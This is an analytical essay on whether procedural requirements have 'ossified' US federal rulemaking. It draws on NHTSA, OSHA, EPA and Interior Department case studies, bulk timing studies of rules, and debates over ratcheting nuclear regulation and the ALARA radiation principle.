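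An agency can publish guidance, such as a policy statement or a technical manual. Guidance does not legally bind anyone, but a company that ignores it risks an enforcement action, so many companies treat it as a rule. Seidenfeld pointed out that courts are less willing to hear a challenge to guidance before an agency has applied it, and that Congress and the White House tend to give it little attention. Junior officials can often issue or change guidance, so a company may hesitate to base a large investment on it.

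A third possibility is the "interim final rule", which takes effect immediately. The agency claims an exception for good cause, promises to consider comments later, and may never issue the final version. McGarity proposed that such rules expire after three years unless the agency finalised them.

Substitutes for formal rules, such as guidance, make ossification harder to test for. An agency that issues few rules may still be regulating a great deal, but with less public scrutiny than the 1946 rulemaking procedure provided. Adding procedure can therefore reduce the accountability it was meant to increase. Companies often respond by asking for the same checks on guidance, and both George W. Bush and Barack Obama had OIRA review important guidance documents.

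Ossification also discourages agencies from correcting existing rules. The EPA must review its national air-quality standards every five years, but McGarity found that it rarely completed these reviews unless someone sued. Experimenting also becomes risky, because an agency may be unable to repeal a rule it tries.

### From car standards to recalls

The best-known case is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety. In 1966 Congress voted unanimously to give the agency power to set standards, expecting it to make manufacturers develop safety technology they otherwise would not have. The law also let the agency order recalls of defective cars, but nobody expected recalls to achieve much. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst showed in a 1990 book that the agency had come to rely mainly on recalls instead of standards that forced manufacturers to develop new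 technology. Their 2017 paper, *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, updates that account.

Between 1968 and 1978 NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases over its rules, including those on antilock brakes and on passive restraints, which protect people automatically in a crash. Judges wanted evidence that a technology worked on the road. But the agency was trying to require technologies that manufacturers were not yet using, and companies could sue before a rule took effect, when nobody had experience complying with it.

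The same courts made recalls easy by requiring NHTSA to show only that a part important for safety had failed in more than a trivial number of cars. It did not have to explain the failures or prove that they had caused any accidents. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 to more than 39 million in 1976–80, while no major new safety standard took effect between 1974 and 1986.

The shift from standards to recalls was probably bad for safety. A 2008 NHTSA survey attributed only 2.4 percent of accidents to vehicle failure and about 95 percent to drivers or road conditions. A standard can make a driver's mistake less likely to cause a crash, or make the crash less deadly, but a recall cannot. The evidence against recalls isn't conclusive, however. Mashaw and Harfst also cite an econometric model by Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benitez Silva in which a recall reduces accidents involving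 the affected vehicle model by 10 percent on average.

Politics also slowed rulemaking. When a court rejected part of the passive-restraint rule in 1972, it left in place a device that stopped a car from starting until the driver fastened the seat belt. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned it in 1974, although supporters thought it might save 10,000 lives a year. During what Mashaw and Harfst call the "Ice Age" of rulemaking, from about 1986 to 2002, White House review delayed proposals, the agency's political appointees had little enthusiasm for new standards, and a powerful committee chairman blocked attempts in Congress to revive them. Mashaw and Harfst call the inactivity "massively over-determined", so it is hard to say how much of it would have disappeared if judges had been more lenient.

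NHTSA began writing more rules again around 2000, mostly because Congress ordered it to, but the new rules largely required equipment that manufacturers were already installing or planning to install. During this period the agency lost only one case, brought by safety advocates who thought a standard was too weak. Mashaw and Harfst think the agency had stopped proposing rules that companies would fight, so the increase in rules and the lack of other court losses may not mean that the process had recovered. The law professor Cary Coglianese has disputed the underlying claims that NHTSA's rulemaking slowed and its recalls surged.

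### Eight years for a workplace standard

The time it takes to make rules is better documented for OSHA. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined all 58 significant standards that OSHA finished between 1981 and 2010. The average standard took 93 months, or nearly eight years, with a range of 15 months to 19 years.

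| Standards finished in | Number | Average months from start to finish | Average months from proposal to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 70 | 30 |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 | 50 |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 | 36 |
| 1981–2010 | 58 | 93 | 39 |

OSHA's statute and the courts' reading of it create some of this work. OSHA must show that each affected industry can comply, both technically and financially, so its staff visit workplaces in one industry after another, usually only where the employer agrees. Any survey of an industry takes at least a year to design and get approved by the White House. The small-business panel takes several months more. After publishing a proposal, OSHA normally holds a public hearing before an administrative law judge, who may let the two sides cross-examine each other's witnesses.

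More than half of the time OSHA took to issue standards passed before it had published a proposal, so the comment period and the hearing cannot be the main cause of the delay. GAO's count also included periods when a standard sat untouched because managers had moved staff to other priorities. In EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, a GAO director admitted that the auditors couldn't always tell why a standard had taken so long.

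The figures do not show steady ossification either. Standards finished in the 2000s took less time than those of the 1990s, and GAO found no clear trend. The scaffolding standard, which took 19 years, began in 1977, before most of the requirements in the first table existed. But the average leaves out every standard that OSHA had not finished. OSHA began work in 1997 on a standard for silica, a dust that causes a fatal lung disease, and did not issue the final rule until 2016. It expected the rule it eventually proposed to save nearly 700 lives a year. The fall in the number of standards finished, from 23 in the 1990s to 10 in the 2000s, may therefore be a better measure of ossification than the average time.

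OSHA issued standards faster when Congress or a court set a timetable. Nine of the 58 standards had one, and these took 55 months on average, about half as long as the rest. Congress excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures, and it may have picked hazards that were easier to deal with, so a deadline alone might not halve the time. But the difference suggests that an agency's priorities matter as well as its procedures.

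Workers can be injured or killed while a safety rule is delayed. Testimony published by the Senate HELP Committee gives the example of dust explosions. In 2006 the federal board that investigates chemical accidents urged OSHA to write a rule on combustible dust. Two years later, with no rule in place, a sugar-dust explosion at a refinery in Georgia killed 14 people.

### The asbestos ban

In 1989, ten years after it began considering a ban on asbestos under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA ordered companies to phase out almost every product that contained it. A federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in 1991, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The Act required the agency to choose the least burdensome way of preventing an unreasonable risk. The court held that the EPA could not ban a product until it had worked out the costs and benefits of milder measures, which it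 mostly had not done. The court also faulted the EPA for waiting until after the public hearings to disclose how it had estimated some of the exposures.

The court's objection was reasonable for some of the products. The EPA expected the whole ban to prevent 148 to 202 deaths and cost $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per death prevented. But banning asbestos pipe would have prevented three deaths at $43 million to $76 million each. As in Mendeloff's example of acrylonitrile, the average cost was reasonable, but some parts of the rule were very expensive.

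The court sent the rule back to the EPA, which could have repeated the analysis product by product but instead gave up on most of the ban. The agency did not ban another existing chemical under the same provision before Congress removed the least-burdensome requirement in 2016. In 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. The case is strong evidence that losing in court can deter an agency for decades, though the main obstacle was a demanding test in one statute rather than the requirements that apply to every agency.

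### Whether the procedures are worth the delay

Bagley thinks that American lawyers overrate procedure. They usually defend it by saying that it makes agencies legitimate in the public's eyes and prevents companies from capturing them. He replies that companies are best able to use it. They can afford to submit thousands of technical pages, and an agency that fears a lawsuit may weaken a rule to satisfy them. He cites a study of EPA rules which found that industry had 170 times as many contacts with the agency as public-interest groups did before a rule was proposed. He also collected 106 decisions on rules from Washington's federal courts in 2015 and 2016. Regulated companies or their trade associations had brought 66 of the cases, and public-interest groups took part in 30.

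Those numbers show who uses the courts, but not whether they were right to sue. Bagley's stronger argument is that courts often review new rules but very rarely review decisions not to write one, so they are unlikely to challenge a captured agency that does nothing. He also observes that congressional Republicans who want less regulation have tried to add procedure, including oral hearings with cross-examination for the most important rules. He does not want to abolish procedure. He thinks the right amount depends on balancing speed against legal rights and accountability, and there is little good evidence on how to do that. Kovacs (2019), in *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, suggests that reformers start from the text of the 1946 Act, which is much less demanding than the requirements judges have added to it.

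Bagley's view has spread beyond law schools. According to the Niskanen Center, a think tank, "abundance" liberals such as the journalist Ezra Klein have adopted it and blame procedure for the government's failure to get things done.

Defenders of the existing system argue that having to explain rules to a judge improves them. Jordan (2000), in *Ossification Revisited*, finds that court review interferes with agencies less than critics claim and can improve their reasoning, although it may also discourage them from writing complex rules. A round of comments might also have caught the error in the report behind OSHA's emergency benzene limit. Hard-look review can protect safety rules as well. In the 1983 case that set out the test, the Supreme Court rejected NHTSA's repeal of its passive-restraint rule because the agency had not considered simply requiring airbags.

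Some evidence also suggests that people want to be consulted even if it takes longer. *Valuing Administrative Democracy* (Feinstein and Walters, 2026) reports experiments in which 5,805 participants were told how an agency had made a policy and asked to judge it. Participants preferred agencies that sought a balanced range of views or had citizens deliberate, and for the most popular methods they accepted delays well beyond the length of a typical rulemaking. But ordinary notice and comment had the weakest effect, and the experiments did not cover White House review or cost-benefit analysis. The results support new kinds of consultation more than the layers of procedure McGarity criticized. It is also easier for people to say they would wait several years for a rule when they are not exposed to the hazard it addresses, such as silica dust at work.

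Others welcome the delay itself. *Embracing Ossification*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, treats slower regulation as a benefit, an argument that will persuade only people who believe that most new rules do more harm than good. *Rulemaking Then and Now* offers a less partisan reason for caution. Congress designed the light procedure of 1946 for agencies with much less power to make law than it later gave them, and that added power may justify stricter checks. The Mercatus Center, a research group that favours free markets, similarly argues for formal hearings on some rules, where a mistake would do more harm than the delay. Nielson, in *Optimal Ossification*, adds that companies can rely on a rule when they invest if it is hard to change.

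Nielson's argument works best when a rule is roughly right and the facts are stable. If a technology is changing quickly, a company may be able to rely on the rule for years after the rule has stopped protecting anyone.

### Heavier burdens for new rules, lighter ones for repeals

Three Supreme Court decisions in 2024 made new rules harder to defend. In *Ohio v. EPA*, the Court suspended an air-pollution rule while a lawsuit was pending, partly because the EPA had not properly answered a comment. This gives agency staff even more reason to answer every comment. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice since 1984 of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, which is a particular problem for agencies applying old laws to new technology. Under *Corner Post*, the six-year limit for suing over a rule starts when the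 rule first harms the company that sues, so a new company can challenge a rule that is decades old.

The Supreme Court has sometimes eased the burden. In *Seven County* (2025), it told judges to defer much more to agencies' environmental impact statements, though the ruling matters more for permits and construction projects than for safety rules.

President Trump's 2025 orders treat new rules and repeals differently. In January he told agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one. In February he extended OIRA review to independent agencies, which Reagan had exempted. These agencies include the NRC, which Trump separately ordered to rewrite its rules. In April he ordered the repeal of a rule on water pressure in showerheads and declared that "notice and comment is unnecessary" because he was ordering the repeal. A memorandum issued the same day directed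 agencies to repeal other "unlawful regulations" without a comment period where they could claim good cause.

Feinstein and Walters doubt that agencies have a legal basis for skipping comments in this way, and note that the EPA has mostly continued to invite them. Repealing a rule also requires rulemaking, and since the airbag case courts have applied the same hard look to repeals. If judges continue to do so, the procedures that delayed many safety rules will also delay their repeal.

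## Whether rulemaking has in fact slowed

The cases behind the ossification thesis, such as NHTSA's retreat to recalls and the EPA's asbestos ban, show how procedure can stop a rule but not how often it does, because scholars picked them for being slow. Researchers who have timed large numbers of rules mostly find that agencies finish a typical rule within two years of proposing it, and that rules subject to more procedure don't take noticeably longer. Whether these findings refute the thesis depends on whether typical rules are a fair test of it.

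### Timing rules in bulk

Coglianese's *In Search of Slowness*, in The Regulatory Review, summarizes the early tests. In 1992 Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong analysed 150 EPA rules and found hardly any link between White House review and the time a rule took. Jordan studied rules that the federal appeals court in Washington sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995. Accounts of his study put the number of cases at 61 or 71, but the agency recovered at least part of what it had wanted in all but five, and often it only had to explain the rule better. The study does not cover the asbestos ban case, which a different appeals court heard. Coglianese reported in 2002 that the number and cost of federal rules did not suggest agencies were retreating from rulemaking. In the same year Stuart Shapiro compared states with different procedures and found that party politics explained the pace of rulemaking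 better than the procedures did.

The largest test is *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), by Jason Webb Yackee, a law professor, and Susan Webb Yackee, a political scientist. It covered every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006, using the Unified Agenda, a twice-yearly list of the rules agencies are working on. Coglianese puts the number of rules at 14,495 but dates the data from 1988. The Yackees tested whether White House review, the small-business analysis and two other requirements lengthened the time from proposal to final rule, controlling for deadlines, budgets and other differences.

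Most rules took less than two years, and all four requirements were associated with faster rulemaking. White House review was associated with additional delay only in the minority of rules that took well over 21 months, and those rules had usually run into another problem first.

An extra review is unlikely to speed up the work itself. The Yackees suggested that agencies pay more attention to rules that the White House will review. The president is also more likely to want those rules, and statistical controls probably don't fully remove that difference. So the study is good evidence that these requirements add little delay after a proposal, but poor evidence that more procedure would speed anything up.

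Johnson, in *Ossification's demise*, found something similar at the EPA. The agency finished its rules of 2001 to 2005 an average of 1.5 to 2 years after proposing them, and it finished those with the largest economic effects faster than others on its agenda. But fewer than 4 percent of the rules were important enough to need White House review, so the overall average could not show much about the effect of that review. Opponents also challenged 75 percent of the most economically important rules in court. Coglianese had put the figure for all EPA rules at 26 percent, far below the 80 percent often quoted from a former head of the agency.

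In the most recent test, *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, Yackee and Yackee (2025) surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states. The answers suggest that state agencies issue many rules, and do so quickly, despite having much the same kinds of procedure as federal agencies. The leaders were describing their own agencies, so their answers may be too favorable.

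### Before and after at the Interior Department

The federal studies included no rules from before the extra procedures were introduced. For comparison, Yackee and Yackee, in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), collected all 2,718 final rules that the Department of the Interior had put out for comment from 1950 to 1990. They chose Interior because its main agencies existed throughout that period and it regulates subjects as varied as endangered species and mining. They took 1976 as the start of the supposedly ossified era.

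| | Up to 1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals per year (from 1955) | 72 | 111 |
| Final rules per year (from 1955) | 62 | 94 |
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Rules finished within 200 days of proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Rules finished within a year of proposal | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

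Much of the increase in Interior's rulemaking came from the Fish and Wildlife Service, which had to carry out the Endangered Species Act of 1973, while the Bureau of Indian Affairs proposed 28 percent fewer rules than before. To check whether the department had switched to less formal methods, Yackee and Yackee also counted press releases, orders from the Secretary and rules issued without public comment, and found no general rise in any of them. None of the 11 Interior officials they interviewed in 2010 thought of guidance as a substitute for a rule, largely because judges deferred more to an agency that had gone through notice and comment. That advantage has shrunk since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in 2024.

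The evidence on speed, though, supported the ossification thesis, since rules took clearly longer after 1975 at all four of the Interior Department's main agencies. The Yackees accepted this but doubted that it was bad, because the department had begun to explain its decisions. In 1959 the Park Service could respond to all the comments on a rule by stating that it had considered "all relevant matters presented", without saying what they were.

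### Pierce's reply

Richard Pierce, a law professor who had long accepted the thesis, replied in the same issue of the journal. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012), he admired the data but argued that it had no bearing on the thesis, for reasons the Yackees had mostly acknowledged.

Pierce's best objection is that the study of Interior Department rules counted only the time after a rule was proposed. Courts don't let a final rule stray far from the proposal, so agencies do much of the work before they propose it. Wendy Wagner and two colleagues studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution and found that the agency spent an average of four years on a rule before the proposal and 1.5 years after it. Pierce applied that ratio to Interior and concluded that a rule that took two years after proposal had taken more than seven in total.

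That goes too far, because a rule about fishing in a wildlife refuge does not need years of engineering studies. But if agencies responded to the courts by preparing their proposals more thoroughly, the added time would fall in the period the Yackees could not observe. Johnson acknowledged that his study has the same gap.

Pierce also thought the dataset held too many minor rules. Like McGarity, he confined the ossification thesis to high-stakes controversies. He equated these roughly with the hundred or so "economically significant" rules a year, those with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. The Yackees had a partial answer, since their 2010 study had found that economically significant rules were no more prone to delay than others. But that study, too, mainly measured time from the proposal.

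His objection to the periods being compared is weaker. He argued that courts had already ossified rulemaking before 1975, and that the Supreme Court partly reversed this in 1973 and 1978 by stopping lower courts from demanding trial-like hearings. He would rather compare rulemaking before and after 1906, when Congress first combined mandatory procedures with court review. In the 1850s, a federal board that no court could overrule cut steamboat explosions by 80 percent in five years, while NHTSA needed almost 20 years for one rule on a well-known hazard.

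Those are two hand-picked cases, the kind of evidence the Yackees were trying to improve on. They had taken their dividing line from McGarity, who wrote in 1992 that rulemaking had become rigid over the previous 15 years. If the burden had eased after 1975, Interior should have finished its rules faster. Pierce called the difference between the two periods relatively small, even though the share of rules finished within 200 days had halved, which was the best evidence for his side in the study.

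### Rules with the largest effects

Two groups with opposite politics have timed economically significant rules from their first listing in the Unified Agenda, so their figures include some of the work done before a proposal. The Cato Institute examined 361 such rules from 2005 to 2014 and found a median of 401 days. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stronger regulation, found in *Unsafe Delays* (2016) that rules finished in 2015 took an average of 3.4 years and those finished in early 2016 took 3.8 years, compared with a usual average of 2.4 years.

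The results are less contradictory than they look. The American Action Forum, which is critical of regulation, complained that Public Citizen had left out rules that agencies finished before listing them. But when Cato dropped the 22 rules of this kind from its own data, the median rose only to 440 days. More of the gap probably comes from comparing an average with a median, because a few very slow rules raise an average a lot but hardly change a median. In Cato's data, 46 percent of the rules took less than a year and 11 percent took more than five years.

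The slow rules are concentrated in certain agencies. According to the Cato Institute, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid typically took just over a year to finish a rule, and the EPA's air office took two and a half years. OSHA finished only four economically significant rules in the decade, and they took ten years on average. Safety+Health's *Public Citizen* reports an OSHA average of 12 years, based on the consumer group's data. Medical Xpress (2014) reports a median of 7.3 years, including preparation, for the FDA's most important rules of 2000 to 2012.

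Economic significance is a poor measure of controversy. Many Medicare rules count as significant because they set what the programme will pay next year, whereas industry fights almost everything OSHA proposes. Pierce was wrong to say that every study of economically significant rules finds ossification, but McGarity's narrower claim about rules that companies will spend heavily to fight still stands.

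It is harder to show that procedure causes the delay. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports that economically significant rules with an advance notice, an optional extra round of consultation, took more than four years. The notice may slow rules down, or agencies may use it for rules that would have been difficult anyway. Similarly, the high averages for 2015 and 2016 may partly reflect an outgoing administration clearing its backlog, including the silica rule.

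White House reviews have become longer. Reviews of proposed rules averaged 44 days under Reagan, and *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) puts the typical review at about two and a half months. Some of the increase is because the White House has mainly reviewed significant rules since 1993. The extra month cannot account for a decade-long rulemaking at OSHA.

Agencies can also move quickly when a president wants them to. The Cato Institute counted 61 major rules that agencies finished by the end of 2012 under the health-insurance and financial laws of 2010. Some were interim final rules, which agencies issue without proposing them first. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) covers 128 major rules issued without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025, 55 of them about COVID-19. Studies that measure time from the proposal leave out such rules, so they miss the fastest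 rulemaking and one of the main ways agencies avoid the usual procedure.

### How slow is too slow

Even a perfect measure of duration would not show whether rules take too long. Yackee and Yackee drew a rule of thumb from McGarity's examples, under which rulemaking is ossified if most rules take more than two years or a significant number take five. By this standard, the Interior Department's rulemaking is clearly not ossified, since only 17 of its rules took five years or more. But the standard is useful only if most of the rules it counts are important.

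Pierce proposed two other standards. One is statutory deadlines, because Congress has the authority to decide how long an agency may take. A 1985 study found that the EPA had met only 17 percent of the 328 deadlines in the Clean Air Act. But Congress sometimes sets deadlines that agencies can't meet. Interior's surface-mining office, for example, missed its deadlines after Congress gave it an unrealistically short time to set up a very complex programme.

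Agencies also face little penalty for missing these deadlines. An official at the Fish and Wildlife Service told the Yackees that deadlines set by courts got absolute priority, while those set by Congress left some latitude. A missed deadline might therefore reflect a small budget or weak penalties just as easily as too much procedure. A better test would be whether agencies miss more deadlines as procedure accumulates, which a single figure from 1985 cannot show.

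Pierce's other standard is the judgement of people who know the agencies well. He wrote that a "veritable army" of them think ossification is a serious problem, and that he knew of none who disagreed. These people know things that no dataset records, including which rules an agency gave up on. But they probably remember the worst fights best, and they may be wrong about the cause. Several officials whom Yackee and Yackee interviewed blamed the department's own lawyers, whose office some rule writers called a "black hole". The lawyers were giving priority to lawsuits, so the courts may still have slowed rules down, though not in the way the thesis describes.

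Neither standard accounts for what the extra time achieves. By OSHA's own estimate, the silica rule would prevent about 58 deaths a month. A month's delay could still be justified if the agency spent it making the rule able to survive in court, because a rule that a judge strikes down saves nobody, but not if the draft just sat on someone's desk. Figures on duration don't distinguish between these two kinds of delay.

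### Rules that nobody attempted

An official who expects a rule to take ten years and then lose in court may never propose it, and no public register records that decision. Interior's steady success rate of 88 or 89 percent could therefore mean that procedure did no harm, or that agencies stopped proposing rules they did not expect to finish. Yackee and Yackee said they could not tell which explanation was right.

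They also conceded that the need for rules might have grown after 1975, in which case 111 proposals a year could still be too few. They checked this against an index of how much government the public wanted, which fell during the 1970s, but public opinion is a poor guide to how many hazards need a rule. McGarity told them over dinner that he had always claimed that rulemaking is worse than it should be, rather than worse than it used to be. They wondered whether anyone could test that claim.

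The usual statistics can be badly misleading. Suppose an agency finishes 20 rules. Sixteen are routine rules on matters such as fees, forms and fishing seasons, and take eight months each. The other four limit serious hazards and take six, eight, ten and twelve years.

| What the agency does | Rules issued | Median time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes everything | 20 | 8 months | 28 months |
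| Never proposes the slowest safety rule | 19 | 8 months | 22 months |
| Never proposes any of the safety rules | 16 | 8 months | 8 months |

Every major safety rule is slow, yet the median completion time stays at eight months, and would do so even if each of those rules took twice as long. The average does reflect the slow rules, but it falls as the agency gives up on them. The success rate stays at 100 percent because it counts only proposed rules, and the agency dropped these before proposing them.

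Studies that start from the statute avoid part of this problem. Haeder and Yackee (2022), in *Handmaidens of the Legislature*, matched nearly 350 statutes from four decades to thousands of rules. Agencies tended to act quickly when Congress had expressly required a rule. When Congress left them more discretion, the timing depended more on the agency's own considerations. One would expect fear of a long fight to matter in those cases.

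Peterson and Napolio (2022), in *Regulatory Productivity in Federal Administration*, linked 38,000 rules to 347 major statutes. For the median statute, agencies had issued half of the rules within three years, and for 90 percent of statutes they had done so within ten. But the calculation includes only rules that agencies issued by 2018. If a statute called for ten rules and the agency wrote two in the first year and then gave up, the agency would look very fast. The Toxic Substances Control Act, with 1,103 rules, is among the most productive statutes in the data, yet the EPA stopped using it to ban existing chemicals after losing the asbestos case.

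When an agency fails to write a new rule, the outdated one sometimes remains as evidence. In 2012 GAO found that the vast majority of the private consensus standards OSHA adopted in its first two years had not changed since, despite decades of advances in equipment and machinery. No law required OSHA to review them, so procedure may not be the only reason. But some experts told GAO that OSHA should be able to update outdated health standards in groups, which suggests that the work of analysing each hazard separately was part of the problem.

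### What this means for safety agencies

OSHA and the EPA both date from 1970, so researchers cannot repeat the before-and-after comparison that the Yackees made at Interior, but they can compare the two with other agencies. According to EHS Today, senators heard at a 2012 hearing that OSHA took 50 percent longer than the EPA to set a standard, and two to five times as long as some other agencies. White House review and the small-business analysis apply to all of these agencies, so they alone cannot explain the difference. OSHA also has its own statutory tests and hearings, and opponents who will use every step available. Nobody has separated the effects of these factors or found out how much of the delay comes from OSHA's own choice of priorities.

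The bulk studies rule out the claim that procedure has stopped American agencies from making rules in general. They provide much less evidence on whether it delays or prevents the rules that companies fight hardest, and major safety rules are often among them. The government-wide median of 13 months is a poor guide to how long a rule on silica exposure takes, and OSHA's record is an equally poor guide to how long Medicare takes to change its payments.

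## Standards that tighten and are seldom loosened

A rule that nobody revises can be too weak, like some of the health standards that OSHA took over in its first two years. Critics of nuclear regulation have the opposite complaint, that its standards keep tightening and hardly ever loosen.

### How a ratchet works

A regulator shows signs of ratcheting when it responds more readily to bad news than to good. A growing rulebook isn't enough to show this, because people keep discovering hazards that need new rules. Suppose that 40 studies of a technology appear, half finding that some hazard is worse than people thought and half finding that one is milder. A regulator that responds equally to both will add about 20 requirements and remove about 20. One that acts on all of the bad news but only a tenth of the good will add about 20 and remove about two, so its rules will become much stricter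 although the evidence as a whole favors neither stricter nor looser rules.

Evidence against a charge of ratcheting would include requirements that the regulator relaxed once experience showed they were unnecessary, and additions that it rejected because they weren't worth the cost. Showing that every addition was sensible when the regulator made it isn't enough. Suppose a hazard would cause $20 million of expected harm over the life of a plant. The regulator requires a $10 million device that prevents 90 percent of the harm, or $18 million. Years later, engineers invent a $1 million sensor that prevents 90 percent of whatever harm is left. With the device in place, $2 million of expected harm remains, so the sensor prevents $1.8 million of harm and the regulator requires it too.

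But the sensor alone would have cut the harm from $20 million to $2 million. In a new plant with the sensor, the $10 million device therefore prevents only another $1.8 million of harm. Both decisions were right, but the regulator should now stop requiring the device in new plants.

Few people have a reason to ask a regulator to repeal a rule that requires a safety device. Companies with existing plants have already paid for the device and may be happy for new competitors to have to buy one. Officials would need another rulemaking to repeal the rule, and they risk blame if an accident follows.

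Small additions compound, too. If a regulator makes 25 additions that each raise the cost of a plant by 3 percent, and removes none, it multiplies the cost by 1.03²⁵, or about 2.09. The last addition looks like 3 percent to the people who approve it, but it adds about 6 percent of the plant's original cost. If the regulator had removed ten of the 25, the cost would have risen by 56 percent instead of 109 percent.

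### Steel, concrete and cable

The best-known account of a ratchet is *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants*, a chapter of a 1990 book by the physicist Bernard Cohen. Cohen compared the NRC's regulation to a ratchet wrench, which only ever tightens a bolt. He cited figures from a single study, which found that regulatory requirements increased the materials needed for a plant of the same output between the early and late 1970s. The plant needed 41 percent more steel, 27 percent more concrete, 50 percent more piping and 36 percent more electrical cable.

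The figures show that plants became more elaborate, but not that the additions were unnecessary. Cohen based that claim on the history of safety research. He argued that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had justified some improvements, which raised costs by only a few percent, and that no other technical development had justified more spending. Research had also found that emergency cooling systems worked better than expected and that radioactive iodine behaved much more favourably in water than people had assumed. Yet he wrote that the NRC did not withdraw early requirements that later experience showed to be too strict. He attributed the tightening to public fear and the resulting political pressure.

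Cohen's history leaves out the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which started when a worker used a candle to check for air leaks. The fire damaged the cables of many safety systems at once, and the NRC responded with stricter requirements for separating and fireproofing such cables. At least some of the tightening in the 1970s therefore followed from a discovery about how plants could fail.

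Cohen exaggerated when he wrote that the NRC never loosened a requirement. In 1988 the agency let companies use realistic calculations of how emergency cooling would perform, instead of deliberately pessimistic ones, because of the kind of research he mentioned. His own chapter contains another example. Local officials refused to take part in the evacuation exercises that the NRC required for the Shoreham plant in New York, and the governor of Massachusetts refused to take part in those for the Seabrook plant. After years of delay, the agency decided that the plants could have their licences anyway. These cases fit a weaker version of the ratchet, in which a regulator loosens its rules, but late and with much more effort than it takes to tighten them.

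New requirements were especially disruptive when they reached plants already under construction. Crews sometimes had to chip out concrete they had just poured. Some builders added features in case the NRC later required them, but it never did. Expecting stricter rules can therefore make a plant more expensive than the actual rules do. Cohen concluded that ratcheting had quadrupled the cost of a reactor, a much more contentious claim than the one about materials.

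### Radiation and the linear model

ALARA, the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle, applies to doses below the NRC's legal limits, which are 5,000 millirem a year for a worker and 100 millirem a year for a member of the public. A chest X-ray gives about 10 millirem.

Doses already within the limits are reduced further because of the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. The NRC notes in its 2026 proposal on radiation protection that cancer risk among survivors of the atomic bombs is roughly proportional to dose down to about 10 rem. Below that, the effect is very hard to detect. The agency's risk estimates imply that if 10,000 people each received 1 rem, five or six would eventually die of cancer as a result. About 2,000 of the 10,000 would die of solid cancers anyway, and chance alone could easily change that number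 by 40 in either direction.

Critics of the model point out that cells can repair damaged DNA, so a small dose may do no harm, or less than a straight line implies. Steven Biegalski, a nuclear engineer quoted in E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026), said there was really no evidence of ill effects at the present limits. But a lack of evidence means little when the expected effect is so hard to detect. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) describes two large, continuing studies of radiation workers that so far support a linear association between dose and some cancers, even at low doses. The NRC also cites a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. In 2021 the agency rejected petitions based on hormesis, the more radical theory that low doses are good for people.

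The linear model doesn't by itself create a ratchet. If each rem does the same harm, preventing it is always worth the same amount of money, and a company can stop when the next reduction would cost more than that. The NRC values this at $5,200 per person-rem, according to the American Institute of Physics. A person-rem is one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. At the NRC's estimates of risk, the figure is equivalent to about $9 million to $10 million per death prevented. A $50,000 shield is worth installing if it prevents 20 person-rem, at $2,500 each, but not if it prevents only four, at $12,500 each.

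### Devanney's argument against ALARA

Jack Devanney, an engineer who has helped to design a new kind of reactor, argues in *ALARA* that the ALARA principle makes it impossible for nuclear power to be cheaper than its competitors. The principle sets no dose at which a company may stop reducing exposure, so the regulator must decide in some other way whether a further reduction is "reasonably achievable". Devanney says that the regulator asks whether the plant can afford the reduction, rather than whether the benefit exceeds the cost. A plant can afford any reduction that leaves it able to compete with other sources of power, so requirements accumulate until nuclear power costs as much as coal or gas.

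Devanney argues in *There are only tradeoffs, part 2* that a nuclear regulator always wants more protection because its only job is to prevent releases of radiation, but that it also needs some applications to stay in business. On his account, it therefore raises costs as far as it can without driving every applicant away. A cheaper reactor lets the regulator ask for more, so investors gain nothing by developing one. Applicants also pay the NRC about $300 for each hour of review, which in his view gives it a reason to prolong the process. He does not show that reviewers have acted on this incentive.

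ALARA has a stopping point in law, but people have not always observed it in practice. The NRC's definition requires "every reasonable effort" to keep doses as far below the limits as is practical, taking into account the costs and benefits of improvements. In its 1975 rule on reactor releases, the agency told companies to value each person-rem at $1,000, or about $5,200 in 2022 dollars. When it rejected the petitions against the linear model in 2021, it repeated that a company need not reach the lowest possible dose or use every possible method. In 2026, though, it admitted that people had often applied its standards "without a reasonable stopping point". Companies had come to think they should use any available means of reducing a dose, partly because they feared enforcement.

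The idea that "reasonable" means affordable has less support. A price per person-rem is the same for a profitable plant as for a struggling one. The NRC found that companies vary widely in how much they will spend to avoid a dose, and that their own benchmarks are generally well above its figure. But the NRC did not set those benchmarks, and companies have other reasons to keep doses low. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reports that work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive because companies must restrict access and do more surveys.

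The effect that Devanney attributes to ALARA also seems far too large. He says that an old plant whose construction is paid off should be able to produce electricity for less than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, and that ALARA raised the cost above 4 cents. A one-gigawatt plant that runs 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so an extra 3 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost it about $237 million a year. The NRC expects its proposal to abolish ALARA and make several other changes to its radiation rules to save the whole industry about $9.5 million a year.

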